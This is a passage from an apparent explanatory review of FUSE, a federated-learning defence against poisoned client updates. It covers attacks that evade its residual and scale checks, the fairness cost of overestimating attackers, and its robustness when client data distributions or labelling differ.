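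An attacker who knows the method can also build an update from the trusted class directions. In the example with the clinic, an attacker could send (2.5, 0). This update has a residual of 0 and a scale below the limit of 3.125, so it passes both tests. A client with only healthy patients should have a loss of 0.5 and therefore a scale of 0.5. The server could compare the update's scale with this value, but FUSE doesn't do so. Even if it did, the attacker could send (0.5, 0), which is what an honest client with only healthy patients would send.

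In a test on CIFAR-10, an attack of this kind reduced accuracy midway through training to 20.9%, compared with 54.1% without the attack. Accuracy partly recovered to 65.6% by the end, compared with 82.4% without it. Three other versions did at least as much damage by mid-training, but those runs stopped before training finished.

Another attack did more damage. To save time and reduce noise, FUSE examines only the last layer of its image models but then averages the complete updates. Training collapsed on all three image datasets when attackers sent an ordinary last layer but reversed and enlarged all the others. On CIFAR-10, training also collapsed when the server examined every layer. A separate limit on the length of the unexamined layers might contain this attack, but it could also harm badly served clients, as length filters do.

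### Guarding against attackers who are not there

In the main tests, the server knew exactly how many attackers there were, but a real server has to guess. In one run on digits with four attackers, accuracy under the worst attack was 92.4% when the server guarded against four attackers and 81.9% when it guarded against two. Guarding against six gave 92.9%, so an operator who looks only at accuracy has good reason to overestimate the number of attackers.

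The excess rejections harm badly served clients. In the next table, ten honest clients take part in each round of training on digits, and the server always rejects four updates. The ranges cover the seven attacks, with one run per attack. The last column shows how much of their fairness weight the fifth of clients with the highest loss keep after the server's rejections.

| Attackers per round | Honest updates rejected | Fairness weight kept |
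|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0–17% | 84–100% |
| 3 | 10–20% | 84–96% |
| 2 | 20–31% | 73–85% |
| 1 | 30–35% | 69–75% |
| 0 | 40% | 61% |

The researchers summarise this as a fall from 84% to 61%. The 84% comes from the least favourable of the seven attacks, and the 61% from the case without attackers. Under most attacks, the server kept at least 99% of this weight when its guess was right, so expecting four attackers when there are none usually loses closer to 40 points than 23.

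Accuracy barely reflects this. In five runs without attackers, guarding against four attackers left accuracy at 93.8% on digits, raised it from 79.1% to 80.1% on characters and lowered it from 82.3% to 79.7% on CIFAR-10.

The server could instead reject only updates whose scores are far above the median, however many there are. In experiments without attackers, a limit of three median absolute deviations above the median rejected 2.8% to 5.7% of honest updates instead of 40%. With attackers present, it caught 71% to 79% of them, compared with 88% to 97% for a fixed number of rejections. The flexible limit seems better for inclusion when attacks are rare and the operator can tolerate missing more of them.

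### When clients differ in more than their mix of classes

FUSE's guarantees assume that examples of a class follow the same distribution at every client. Hospitals may have different shares of ill patients, but the data from ill patients must be distributed the same way at each hospital. This assumption fails if some of them are children's hospitals, or if hospitals use different cameras or diagnostic criteria.

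An appendix to *FUSE* tests a partial violation on CIFAR-10 by giving each client's images their own colour and lighting changes, rotations, or other damage, while leaving the trusted examples unaltered. The server still rejected only 1.4% to 2.0% of honest updates, and the highest-loss clients kept at least 98.5% of their fairness weight. With moderate damage, accuracy was 51.8% without an attack and 51.0% under the worst attack. These runs lasted only 300 rounds, which partly explains the low accuracy.

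This is encouraging for hospitals with different cameras. But a rotated picture of a horse still has the label "horse", so the test does not cover clients that label the same thing differently. A hospital that uses a stricter definition of a disease will label some patients healthy who are labelled ill in the trusted data. Its update for those patients would point away from the trusted direction for illness and could leave a large residual, just as flipped labels would. The server would probably reject the hospital first. None of the seven attacks used flipped labels, so the tests don't show how FUSE treats the saboteur or the hospital.

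The method also assumes that clients take one small training step per round, but in federated averaging they usually take many. With five steps on the digits, the median residual of honest updates rose from 0.14 to 0.36. FUSE caught 79% of attackers, down from 88%, and rejected 8% of honest updates, up from 5%.
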